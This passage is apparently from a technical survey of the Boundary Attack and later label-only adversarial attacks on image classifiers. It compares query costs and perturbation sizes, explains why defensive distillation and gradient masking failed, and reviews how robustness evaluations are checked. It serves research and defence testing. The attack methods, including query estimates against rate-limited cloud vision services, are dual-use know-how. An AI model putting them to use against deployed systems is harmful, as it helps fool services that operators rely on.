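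*Drift Theory in Continuous Search Spaces* (Akimoto, Auger and Glasmachers, 2018) analyzes a simpler search that, like the Boundary Attack, gets one yes-or-no answer from each query. The algorithm looks for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function by adding Gaussian noise to its best point so far and keeping the result if it is at least as low. The noise becomes larger after a success and smaller after a failure. The paper proves upper and lower bounds on the expected time to reach a given precision, and both grow in proportion to the number of dimensions.

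The two problems also share a formula. Akimoto and colleagues show that, when the dimension n is large, a candidate cuts the distance by a fraction ρ/n with probability Φ(−ρ/s − s/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and s is the step length relative to the distance, multiplied by √n. The survival condition for the flat boundary gives the same expression at 45°, with ρ = εn and s = δ√n. At other angles, tan θ only rescales ρ and s. Their theorem does not cover the Boundary Attack, because the search they analyze has no boundary to stay behind and adjusts its steps by a different rule.

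Better step sizes could not remove the dependence on n. Maho and colleagues derive an attacker's best move in the plane that contains the original image, the current image and one random sideways direction. If the attacker knew the slope of the boundary in that plane, the best move would multiply the distance to the original image by cos ψ, where ψ is the angle between the perturbation and the boundary's normal within the plane. For a random direction, tan ψ is tan θ · g/√n, so the average relative reduction is about tan²θ/(2n). This is six times the rate computed above but still proportional to 1/n. Akimoto and colleagues use a similar comparison for their lower bound, with an algorithm that always picks the ideal step length for its random direction.

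Maho and colleagues apply this in their attack, SurFree. For each random direction, it tries several angles on both sides until one works, then refines that angle by binary search. They prove that, on a flat boundary, taking the best angle for each direction in a full set of mutually perpendicular sideways directions reaches the closest adversarial point. A full set has n − 1 directions, so the guarantee requires at least n − 1 queries.

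*QEBA* (2020), which introduced another label-only attack, also attributes the Boundary Attack's slow convergence to its randomly sampled steps. Under the flat-boundary formula, an attacker can save many queries only by choosing better directions. The factor 1/√n arises because Gaussian noise spreads each step evenly over all n numbers in the image.

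## How small the perturbations get and how many queries they take

Brendel and colleagues compared the Boundary Attack's final perturbations with those of three gradient-based attacks. They used 1,000 random test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 250 from ImageNet. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, they attacked the networks on which Carlini and Wagner had developed their own attack. For ImageNet, they attacked pretrained VGG-19, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 models. They reported the median MSE, so half of the images needed a larger perturbation than the reported value.

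### Converged runs against gradient attacks

The three attacks used for comparison were the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM), Carlini and Wagner's attack, and DeepFool. DeepFool treats the network as linear near the current image, finds the boundary that would then be closest, moves the image there, and repeats.

| Network | FGSM | DeepFool | Carlini and Wagner | Boundary Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
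| MNIST network | 4.2 × 10⁻² | 4.3 × 10⁻³ | 2.2 × 10⁻³ | 3.6 × 10⁻³ |
| CIFAR-10 network | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| VGG-19 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| ResNet-50 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Inception-v3 | 9.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 6.5 × 10⁻⁸ |

On ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack's perturbation is smaller than Carlini and Wagner's and slightly larger than DeepFool's. MSE is a squared measure, so the gaps are narrower in distance, and the Boundary Attack ends about 15% farther from the original than DeepFool. On MNIST it ends 28% farther from the original than Carlini and Wagner's attack. It has the smallest perturbation only on CIFAR-10, by a margin too small to mean much.

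The comparison with Carlini and Wagner's attack probably makes the Boundary Attack look better than it should. Carlini and Wagner's attack did worse than DeepFool on four of the five networks, and Brendel and colleagues ran it with default settings, which may not suit perturbations this small. DeepFool is the tougher benchmark on ImageNet, where the Boundary Attack ends 12% to 24% farther from the original image than DeepFool does. That is still a good result for an attack that never receives a gradient. These networks were undefended. On networks that hide their gradients, FGSM failed while the Boundary Attack still worked.

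The paper does not give the pixel scale of these scores, but it is almost certainly 0 to 1. An MSE of 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ is then a typical change of 0.08 brightness levels out of 255, whereas on a scale of 0 to 255 it would be 0.0003 levels, which is implausibly small. Ordinary image files store only whole levels, so an attacker who has to upload one gains nothing from the last part of a converged run.

In the targeted test, Brendel and colleagues compared the Boundary Attack only with the Carlini and Wagner attack. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the target was the next label in the list, so an image of a 3 had to be classified as a 4. On ImageNet, they drew the target label at random and used the same one for both attacks.

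| Network | Carlini and Wagner | Boundary Attack | Extra distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST network | 4.8 × 10⁻³ | 6.5 × 10⁻³ | 16% |
| CIFAR-10 network | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 5% |
| VGG-19 | 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 32% |

The Boundary Attack does slightly worse in all three comparisons. Its targeted perturbations are also longer than its untargeted ones, by a factor of nearly six on VGG-19.

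### What a converged run costs

Brendel and colleagues compared the attacks by counting passes through ResNet-50, averaged over 20 images, so that the results would not depend on how well each attack was programmed. A forward pass computes the network's answer for an image, and a backward pass computes a gradient. DeepFool needed about 7 forward and 37 backward passes, Carlini and Wagner's attack needed 16,000 of each, and the Boundary Attack needed 1.2 million forward passes and no backward passes.

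If forward and backward passes count equally, that is nearly 40 times as many passes as Carlini and Wagner's attack needs and about 27,000 times as many as DeepFool needs. This is merely slow for someone testing their own network, but someone attacking a remote service has to send a query for every forward pass. According to *HopSkipJumpAttack*, Google's cloud vision service allowed 1,800 requests a minute when the paper appeared, and at that rate a converged run on one photograph would take about 11 hours. The basic Boundary Attack also draws each candidate only after receiving the answer to the previous one, whereas HopSkipJump sends most of its queries in batches that a GPU can process in parallel.

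### When the change becomes hard to see

Brendel and colleagues acknowledged that the attack takes many queries but replied that an attacker rarely needs to run it to convergence, since a perturbation that people will not notice takes far fewer steps. In their plots of distance against number of queries for 12 images, most of the reduction came very early. In the targeted example with the Dalmatian and the tiger cat, about 10,000 queries gave an image that people would clearly call a cat, with no trace of the Dalmatian.

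They made these judgements by eye, on a handful of pictures. *HopSkipJumpAttack* provides a better check by reporting the median L2 distance at fixed numbers of queries. The table below gives its results for 100 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50, with pixel values from 0 to 1. OPT is another label-only attack.

| Attack | Untargeted, 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 20,000 | Targeted, 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 20,000 |
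|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| OPT | 33.60 | 13.91 | 5.26 | 84.38 | 71.83 | 53.78 |
| HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

For a photograph of this size, a distance of 1 means a typical change of 0.66 brightness levels. The Boundary Attack's median untargeted perturbation is about 21 levels after 5,000 queries, which looks like heavy grain, and below 2 levels after 20,000, which hardly anyone would notice. These figures support the reply of Brendel and colleagues well for untargeted attacks, if "far fewer" means about 20,000 queries and not 5,000.

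This holds up less well for targeted attacks, where the median change is still about 27 levels at 20,000 queries, so the tiger cat was probably an easier case than most. *HopSkipJumpAttack* reports that the targeted Boundary Attack needs around 25,000 queries to reach inconspicuous perturbations on ImageNet.

How well the Boundary Attack performs therefore depends on the number of queries allowed. With 5,000 queries it is much worse than OPT in untargeted attacks on photographs, and with 20,000 it is about twice as good. The converged ResNet-50 score in the 2017 paper corresponds to an L2 distance of 0.12, about 1/22 of the median at 20,000 queries. The two papers used different images and possibly different copies of the network, but those differences could hardly explain so large a gap.

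The gap is narrower on smaller images, consistent with the estimate that queries grow in proportion to the number of pixels. On CIFAR-10, the median distance after 20,000 queries was 0.27 on a ResNet, about twice the 0.13 that the converged runs reached in 2017. On MNIST, 20,000 queries were enough for the attack to converge, with a median distance of 1.50, close to HopSkipJump's 1.48 and below the 2017 figure of 1.68 on a different network.

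The slow start is harder to explain. The untargeted distance on photographs fell by only 13% between 1,000 and 5,000 queries, then twelvefold by 20,000. On a flat boundary, early steps should take fewer queries than later ones. The step-size rule is the more likely cause, and Brunner and colleagues also found it unreliable in short runs.

### What later attacks do with the same labels

*HopSkipJumpAttack* mainly criticises the Boundary Attack for discarding every rejected candidate, although each rejection carries information about where the boundary lies. HopSkipJump queries the classifier on a batch of randomly perturbed copies of a boundary point. It then averages the random directions, counting those that stay adversarial as positive and the rest as negative, to estimate the direction perpendicular to the boundary. Ray-search methods such as OPT, Sign-OPT and RayS instead search for the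 direction from the original image along which the label changes at the shortest distance.

HopSkipJump beat the Boundary Attack at every query budget in the table above. In the same paper's test on the small images of CIFAR-10, about 70% of HopSkipJump's adversarial examples changed no pixel value by more than 8 levels after 1,000 queries, and the Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to match that. This test measured L∞ distance, which puts the Boundary Attack at a disadvantage.

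### Its standing in 2025 and 2026

Three recent papers on label-only attacks credit the Boundary Attack with opening the field, or count it among the earliest methods, but leave it out of their experiments. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tests against 13 other attacks and describes the Boundary Attack as highly inefficient because it relies almost entirely on random sampling. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls it pioneering but blames its "extremely low query efficiency" on a blind search. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) credits it with introducing the label-only setting. Because none of the three gives it a success rate, its current rank has to be inferred from the results of attacks that had already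 outperformed it and of attacks built on its random walk.

Liu and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet images without a target label and let each pixel value change by at most 0.05 on the 0-to-1 scale (about 13 levels).

| Attack | Success within 50 queries | Within 1,000 | Within 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 6.0% | 20.5% | 21.0% |
| RayS | 16.5% | 89.5% | 100% |
| The new attack of Liu and colleagues | 55.0% | 97.5% | 100% |

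The new attack chooses its first direction from the image's frequency content, which requires no queries, and then flips the signs of whole groups of pixels. It succeeds within 50 queries, which shows how much the usual query budget has shrunk since 2017. The Boundary Attack could not adjust its step sizes even once in that many queries.

Published results for HopSkipJump disagree. *HopSkipJumpAttack* reports a median L∞ distance of 0.017 on a ResNet-50 after 5,000 queries, so more than half of the images should have been within a limit of 0.05, yet Liu and colleagues report 21%. *ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) reports an even lower rate, 12.7% within 10,000 queries on a ResNet-50 with the same limit, compared with 98.8% for RayS. The *ADBA* tests used the newest published weights for the network, which may be harder to attack, or HopSkipJump may have been run with unsuitable settings.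 RayS is clearly the better choice under this measure, but the size of its lead over HopSkipJump is uncertain, and so is any estimate for the Boundary Attack based on HopSkipJump's results.

In direct measurements on the same L∞ scale, the Boundary Attack's median untargeted distance on ResNet-50 was 0.234 after 5,000 queries and 0.030 after 20,000. As a rough estimate, it would fail on most images under the budgets that Liu and colleagues used and succeed on most with four times as many queries.

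Targeted attacks remain difficult for all of these methods. Yuan and colleagues attacked DenseNet-121, another photograph classifier, on 1,000 ImageNet images, using one example picture of the target class and a very loose L∞ limit of 0.2 (51 levels). Within 5,000 queries, their attack succeeded on 40.2% of images, HopSkipJump on 35.5%, Sign-OPT on 6.1%, and RayS on none. On ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack's median targeted L∞ distance after 5,000 queries was 0.596, about three times that limit.

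Xu and colleagues compared their own ray-search method, ARS-OPT, with three descendants of the Boundary Attack that keep its random walk but choose the steps better. The Biased Boundary Attack uses smoother noise and a substitute model. The Evolutionary Attack, first designed for face recognition, adapts its sampling distribution to the steps that have worked, and AHA uses the whole history of queries. The table gives the mean L2 distance on 1,000 ImageNet images for two networks, Inception-v4 and the newer Swin Transformer. The reduced version of ARS-OPT searches only 9,408 dimensions.

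| Attack | Inception-v4, untargeted, 10,000 queries | Inception-v4, targeted, 20,000 | Swin, untargeted, 10,000 | Swin, targeted, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased Boundary Attack | 14.19 | 22.63 | 14.08 | 15.98 |
| Evolutionary Attack | 10.84 | 15.61 | 15.74 | 16.56 |
| AHA | 8.52 | 8.12 | 17.02 | 13.72 |
| HopSkipJump | 11.65 | 19.52 | 10.64 | 12.75 |
| Sign-OPT | 8.79 | 16.28 | 9.90 | 19.95 |
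| ARS-OPT | 9.30 | 12.69 | 7.21 | 6.96 |
| ARS-OPT, reduced | 3.92 | 7.38 | 3.99 | 3.79 |

AHA, a random walk with a memory, is still competitive on Inception-v4. It beats HopSkipJump in both the targeted and untargeted tests, and in the targeted one it comes within 10% of the best result in the table. But AHA also searches a smaller space, so the fair comparison is with the reduced version of ARS-OPT, which is more than twice as good in the untargeted test. On Swin, all three descendants of the Boundary Attack do worse than HopSkipJump.

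This ranking also depends on the number of queries. After 2,000 queries in untargeted attacks on Inception-v4, the Biased Boundary Attack had a mean distance of 28.44 and HopSkipJump 44.53. The Biased Boundary Attack was ahead because its substitute model supplies useful directions from the start, but by 10,000 queries HopSkipJump had the smaller mean distance.

Xu and colleagues count an attack as successful if the L2 distance is below √(0.001 · n), where n is the number of values in the image. For a 224-pixel photograph the limit is 12.3, which is a typical change of 8 levels per value. Against CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, Sign-OPT met that limit on 19.4% of images within 10,000 queries and ARS-OPT on 30.7%. With two substitute models to guide it, their method reached 78.8%. On ResNet-50, an older and probably easier target, the Boundary Attack's median distance was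 32 after 5,000 queries and 2.7 after 20,000, so it would miss the limit on most images with 5,000 queries and meet it on most with 20,000.

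## Why hiding gradients and scores did not stop attacks

Several defences from 2015 to 2018 assumed that a model is hard to attack if its gradients are useless to the attacker. People can similarly assume that an online service is hard to attack if it returns only a label. The Boundary Attack is evidence against both assumptions, because it uses only labels and still finds misclassified images close to the originals. It was not the first such evidence, and hiding information does force attackers to make more queries.

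### Who relied on hidden gradients

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) argued for the first assumption in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. If a model has large gradients, a small change to the image changes the output a lot, so the attacker needs only a small perturbation. They concluded that a defender should make the gradients smaller, and proposed a training method, defensive distillation, to do it.

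To test the defence, they took 100 handwritten digits and tried to turn each one into each of the nine other digits, changing at most 112 of the 784 pixels. The attack, which used the network's derivatives to choose the pixels, succeeded in 95.89% of attempts on the ordinary network and 0.45% on the distilled one. On CIFAR-10 the rate fell from 87.89% to 5.11%, and accuracy on unaltered images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. In July 2016, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel) reported that the defence also withstood FGSM. According to *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019), people considered the defence unbeatable at the time.

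Large gradients make a model easy to attack, but small gradients at the original image don't show that the decision boundary is far away. The output can be almost flat around an image and then change abruptly a short distance away. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) criticizes gradient masking for this reason.

The assumption about labels is harder to attribute to anyone. Brendel and colleagues wrote only that the risk to deployed systems had been unclear. Papernot and colleagues did not think secrecy was enough. They gave their attacker access to the trained network because, they reasoned, a skilled outsider could train a similar one and transfer adversarial examples from it.

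### How defensive distillation hides the gradient

The last layer of most classifiers is a softmax, which turns a list of raw scores, called logits, into probabilities that add up to 1. Defensive distillation uses a softmax with an extra number T, the temperature:

F_i = e^(z_i/T) / Σ_l e^(z_l/T).

Here z_i is the logit for label i, F_i is its probability, and the sum runs over all labels. An ordinary softmax has T = 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more equal, and a lower one pushes the largest towards 1 and the rest towards 0. The training has four steps:

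1. Train a first network, the teacher, with the softmax at a high temperature such as 100.
2. Run the teacher on the training images and record its probabilities. An untidy 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1".
3. Train a second network of the same shape on the same images, with the recorded probabilities in place of the labels and the same high temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network as the classifier.

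Papernot and colleagues worked out how quickly the probability of label i changes with x_j, the j-th number in the image. Their result can be written as

∂F_i/∂x_j = (1/T) · F_i · Σ_l F_l · (∂z_i/∂x_j − ∂z_l/∂x_j).

The factor 1/T makes gradients smaller at higher temperatures if the logits stay the same. Papernot and colleagues expected the network's weights to preserve this low sensitivity after the temperature returned to 1, but said this needed more formal analysis.

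Training rewards a confident answer, and since the softmax divides every logit by T = 100, the network learns to produce logits about 100 times larger. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that the absolute values of the logits on MNIST added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. Larger logits also have larger derivatives, which cancels the factor 1/T.

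When the temperature drops to 1, nothing scales the large logits down any more. The table shows an invented example with three labels, in which distillation has multiplied each logit by 100.

| Label | Ordinary logit | Probability | Distilled logit | Probability at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 0.947 | 400 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.047 | 100 | about 10⁻¹³⁰ |
| 9 | −1 | 0.006 | −100 | about 10⁻²¹⁷ |

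The smallest positive number that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can store is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the last two probabilities to zero. Every term that matters in the gradient formula contains a product of two different labels' probabilities. All those products are now zero, and so is the gradient. Papernot and colleagues measured a mean gradient below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at T = 100, compared with 8 without distillation. Saturated probabilities explain this result better than the researchers' own interpretation, which was that the network had become smoother.

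The label depends only on which logit is largest. Multiplying every logit by the same number, so that a largest logit of 4 becomes 400 in the distilled network, changes neither the labels nor the decision boundary. Papernot and colleagues had noted that lowering the temperature does not alter the order of the classes. A random walk that uses only labels therefore works the same way at T = 1 as at T = 100. A score-based attack can fail on such a network because the two scores it compares are both 1, which makes the estimated gradient zero.

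### Earlier doubts about distillation

Carlini and Wagner published their doubts about defensive distillation in July 2016, 17 months before the Boundary Attack. They divided the logits by T before the softmax, which brings them back to an ordinary size and restores the gradient. They also simplified the rule for choosing which pixels to change. With these changes, the attack that Papernot and colleagues had used reached the chosen wrong label on 96.4% of images against a distilled network, and changed 4.7% of the pixels on average. The modified attack succeeded 86% of the time on an ordinary network. Carlini and Wagner warned that this comparison was not entirely fair, since they had tuned the changes for distilled networks, but there was no sign that distillation helped.

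A month later, the same two researchers published *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which introduced the gradient-based attack that Brendel and colleagues later used as a benchmark. The attack works on the logits, so saturated probabilities don't affect it, and it succeeded on every image they tried on the distilled networks. They also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. The older attack failed more often as the temperature rose, but the mean distance to the new attack's adversarial examples had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05).

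Distillation did not stop transfer attacks either. Carlini and Wagner built adversarial examples that an ordinary network strongly misclassified, then tested them on a distilled network. Nearly all of them fooled it once the margin on the ordinary network between the wrong label's logit and the next highest was 40. A margin of 20 was enough for transfer between two ordinary networks.

Dividing the logits by T makes most attacks work again on a distilled network, but FGSM still fails, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* reports that TGSM, a targeted relative of FGSM, succeeds. The softmax formula suggests why. A targeted attack increases the logarithm of the target label's probability, and taking the logarithm removes the factor F_i that had made the gradient zero. This leaves the difference between the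 derivatives of two logits, which is generally not zero. This works only if the program computes the logarithm directly from the logits, before any rounding.

### The Boundary Attack on distilled networks

Brendel and colleagues trained two distilled networks, one on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10, using Carlini and Wagner's published code and training procedure. They gave the Boundary Attack only the most probable label and measured the median MSE of its final perturbations.

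| Attack | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 4.2 × 10⁻² | fails | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | fails |
| Boundary Attack | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | 4.2 × 10⁻³ | 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |

Brendel and colleagues call the perturbations "fairly similar" for the two kinds of network and conclude that distillation does not significantly increase robustness. That is right for MNIST, where the distance rises by 8%, but on CIFAR-10 the MSE more than doubles, which makes the perturbation about 1.5 times as long. Carlini and Wagner's attack gave similar results in targeted tests. Its average L2 distance rose from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10, a factor of 1.8, and from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST. The distilled CIFAR-10 network was therefore somewhat harder to fool with two very different attacks. It is uncertain whether distillation caused this, because a separately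 trained network has a slightly different boundary anyway.

Distillation gives little practical protection. On CIFAR-10, it raises the typical change an attack makes to an image from about 0.6 to 0.9 brightness levels out of 255, and both are too small to see.

FGSM is a weak comparison here, since stronger gradient-based attacks had already beaten distillation in 2016. The Boundary Attack's advantage is that the attacker does not need to know there is a defence. Carlini and Wagner had to find out why the existing attack failed and then repair it for distillation, whereas Brendel and colleagues ran the same attack on the ordinary and the distilled network. They name another defence of the same kind, in which a training penalty pushes the network's sigmoid units to the flat ends of their range. Brendel and Bethge had published a rebuttal of it earlier in 2017.

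### Masked gradients in other defences

Other defences failed in the same way as defensive distillation. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the model, but none offered a mathematical proof. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for a kind of gradient masking that follows from the design of the defence. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partially, within the perturbation limits that each original paper had set.

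Athalye and colleagues distinguish three reasons a defence's gradients can be useless to an attacker, and they get around each one differently. Some defences contain a step that has no useful derivative, such as rounding. If this step cleans the image first and returns nearly the same image, the attack runs it normally but computes the gradient as if it changed nothing. Other defences add randomness, so the gradient from one run does not match the next. Here the attack averages the gradient over many random draws. In a third group, the model feeds its output back through itself many times, and the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes. For these defences, the attack searches over a different set of variables whose gradients do not vanish or explode.

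| Defence | Accuracy under attack, as first reported | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (replaces each pixel value by a row of 0s and 1s) | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| Image transformations such as rebuilding the image from clean patches | over 60% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (moves the image towards more typical images) | 46% | 9% |

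Although none of these results came from a label-only attack, they bear on such attacks because one of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list is that an attack without access to the gradients does better than one with it. An attacker with full access can do everything that an outsider can, so if the outsider does better, something is wrong with the gradient-based attack. The thermometer paper already contained such a result. Its full-access attack left accuracy at 80%, but adversarial examples transferred from another network lowered it to 67%.

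*Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) points out that a defence can mask its gradients by accident. This is the main reason to run a label-only attack even on a defence that was not designed to hide anything.

### Label-only attacks as a check on defences

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends trying at least one gradient-free attack and at least one label-only attack on any new defence, and gives the Boundary Attack as its label-only example. Brendel and Rauber, two of the Boundary Attack's inventors, were among the paper's co-authors. Score-based attacks are not enough, because they also fail when a model's output stays constant over a region. Carlini and colleagues write that "defenses can do less to accidentally prevent" label-only attacks.

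Gradient-based and label-only attacks should be compared image by image, because equal average success rates can hide gradient masking. If each attack succeeds on 60% of images, but the label-only attack succeeds on many where the gradient-based attack fails, the defence probably masks gradients on those images. Carlini and colleagues expect very few such cases in a sound evaluation, and regard a gradient-based attack that does worse overall than a label-only one as strong evidence of masking.

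*REGroup* (2020), which combines the rankings of several generative classifiers into one prediction, ran the Boundary Attack and two other gradient-free attacks to check for gradient masking. The defended model beat an ordinary softmax classifier under both gradient-based and gradient-free attacks, which the paper says "shows REGroup is not masking the gradients". But a comparison with an ordinary classifier cannot show that. The relevant comparison is between the two kinds of attack on the same defended model.

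*Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) makes the right comparison, although without a label-only attack. It measures accuracy under a strong gradient-based attack and under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that includes one gradient-free attack, Square, which uses the model's scores. The two accuracies were similar, so Square found little that the gradient-based attacks had missed. AutoAttack is a reasonable substitute for the Boundary Attack when a network's scores are well behaved, and it takes much less computation, but it is less reliable against a defence that flattens the scores.

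### What a failed label-only attack leaves open

A label-only attack that succeeds where gradient attacks fail shows that the model is vulnerable, because anyone can check the adversarial example. If the attack fails, there are several possible explanations besides robustness. The most likely is that the attack stopped too early, as it probably does on photographs with Foolbox's default settings. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of iterations to see whether the success rate rises. They also advise running any new attack on defences already known to be broken. A distilled network would be a good control, since the Boundary Attack should defeat it.

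Gradient-free attacks can also fail because the model is randomised. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that this was the most common reason, while Brendel and colleagues had made a more optimistic prediction in 2017. The Boundary Attack keeps an image after one favourable answer, so one lucky answer near the boundary can move the walk to a point that the model usually classifies correctly.

The attack may also be searching for the wrong kind of perturbation. The ordinary Boundary Attack reduces the L2 distance, and may well fail for that reason alone when used to test a defence against small L∞ changes. If it does find a small L2 perturbation, but one that exceeds the stated L∞ limit, Carlini and colleagues would count the result as useful research but not as a break of the defence.

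Passing every check does not prove that a defence works. Carlini and colleagues describe their own list as neither necessary nor sufficient, and say that some completely ineffective defences probably satisfy all of it. They consider it essential to test with an adaptive attack, meaning one that somebody designs against the specific defence after reading how it works. An off-the-shelf label-only attack is not adaptive. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) observed that researchers had begun to treat the warning signs of Athalye and colleagues as a sufficient test. They argue that the signs do not cover every case of obfuscation, so their absence does not rule it out. Athalye and colleagues had said much the same when they published the signs.

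### What hiding the scores does achieve

Hiding the scores increases the number of queries an attack needs, sometimes greatly. Brunner and colleagues ran the label-only attack of Ilyas and colleagues, which estimates gradients from labels, in targeted attacks on an Inception-v3 network. No run succeeded before 276,000 queries, and the median was 2.48 million. Ilyas and colleagues had reported a median of 11,550 for the version that reads scores, so the label-only attack needed about 215 times as many queries. At 1,800 requests a minute, the rate limit that Google's vision service once had, the median attack would take about six minutes per image with scores and 23 hours without them.

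This ratio applies to one label-only attack, not to all of them. In the same experiments, an improved version of the Boundary Attack, also using only labels, needed a median of 5,432 queries, which Brunner and colleagues point out is fewer than the score-based attack needed. Their comparison somewhat favors their own method, because they counted a success when the L2 distance was below 25.89. That is the largest L2 distance possible when no pixel value changes by more than 0.05, so their test accepts every perturbation within the L∞ limit, but also some that change single pixels by more. Even so, the gap of 215 times seems to come mostly from an attack that was badly suited to labels. The original Boundary Attack succeeded on only 33% of the images within 15,000 queries, so its median was above 15,000, though far from certain to be in the millions.

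Athalye and colleagues argue that an evaluation should not count a defence as more robust because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. Carlini and colleagues add an old principle from cryptography, that a defender should assume the attacker knows how the system works. Both arguments concern what a model can withstand in the worst case. The operator of a paid service also benefits when an attack needs more queries, because each query costs the attacker money and gives the operator another chance to notice the attack. For that operator, withholding scores is a cheap and sensible measure, as long as nobody takes it to mean that the model is robust.

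### When the model itself is more robust

Some defences, such as adversarial training, do move the boundary. Adversarial training teaches the network to classify adversarial examples correctly. At each training step, the program searches within a given limit for the perturbation that increases the loss the most, then adjusts the network's weights to lower that loss. If this succeeds, the network changes the labels it gives to images near each training image, whereas distillation changes only the scores. A label-only walk then has to stop farther from the original image, because the network now classifies the nearer adversarial examples correctly.

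Athalye et al. found no sign of obfuscated gradients in the best-known version of adversarial training, by Madry et al. The gradient-based attack that Athalye et al. used could change each pixel value by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. It left a network trained this way with 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 but reduced one with thermometer encoding alone to 0%. A network that combined the two defenses kept only 30%, probably because the encoding had weakened the attack used in training.

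Carlini and colleagues warn that adversarial training with a one-step attack such as FGSM can teach a network to mask its gradients, so the defence stops that attack but few others.

The 47% accuracy is encouraging but does not guarantee the same robustness against a label-only attacker. He knows less than an attacker with full access, so he cannot succeed on an image where every possible full-access attack fails. But the 47% was measured under particular gradient-based attacks, and a better attack of any kind could lower it. The figure also covers only L∞ changes of limited size, and Athalye and colleagues note that training on these gives limited protection against other kinds of change. Since the Boundary Attack reduces L2 distance, it may find weaknesses that the 47% does not cover.

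Some direct evidence comes from the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, where Brunner and colleagues ran the plain Boundary Attack in targeted mode against the five best-defended models. They learned from correspondence that most of the winning models used a form of adversarial training. After 1,000 queries per image, the median L2 distance was 20.2 on 64-by-64-pixel images. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, as seems likely, that is a typical change of about 46 brightness levels, which would be easy to see. With so few queries, though, the attack would probably have left a large perturbation on an undefended network as well, and they did not report that comparison.

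## Sampling smooth, low-frequency noise

The Boundary Attack's Gaussian noise changes every number in the image independently of its neighbours, so it looks like television static. Brunner and colleagues point out that adjacent pixels in photographs usually have similar colours, and that robust models have become better at resisting static. In 2018, their group and one at Cornell University replaced the static with smooth noise, whose brightness changes gradually across the image.

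### Frequency in an image

The frequency of a pattern is how often its brightness rises and falls over a given distance. A clear sky that darkens slowly towards the top has a low frequency, and a fine checkerboard has a high one. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) measures how much of each frequency an image contains. For a row of d pixel values x₀ to x_(d−1), it computes d numbers called coefficients:

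V_j = N_j · Σ_i x_i · cos[π(i + ½)j / d], where N₀ = √(1/d) and every other N_j = √(2/d).

V₀ is proportional to the average brightness of the row. Each remaining V_j measures how closely the row follows a cosine wave with j half-waves from one end to the other. The table gives the coefficients for two rows of four pixels.

| Pixel values | V₀ | V₁ | V₂ | V₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30, 40 | 50 | −22.3 | 0 | −1.6 |
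| 10, 40, 10, 40 | 50 | −11.5 | 0 | −27.7 |

Both rows have the same average. The first rises smoothly, and almost all of its variation is in V₁. The second alternates, and most of its variation is in V₃.

The inverse transform rebuilds the pixel values exactly from the coefficients. The DCT also preserves L2 length. In the first row, the squares of the pixel values add up to 3,000, and so do the squares of the unrounded coefficients. Coefficients with an L2 length of 4 therefore become a noise pattern with an L2 length of 4.

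To apply the DCT to an image, the program transforms the rows and then the columns of each colour channel. This gives a d × d table of coefficients for each channel, with the lowest frequencies in the top left corner. JPEG compression uses the DCT because these low frequencies contain most of what people recognise in a photograph.

### Drawing the noise

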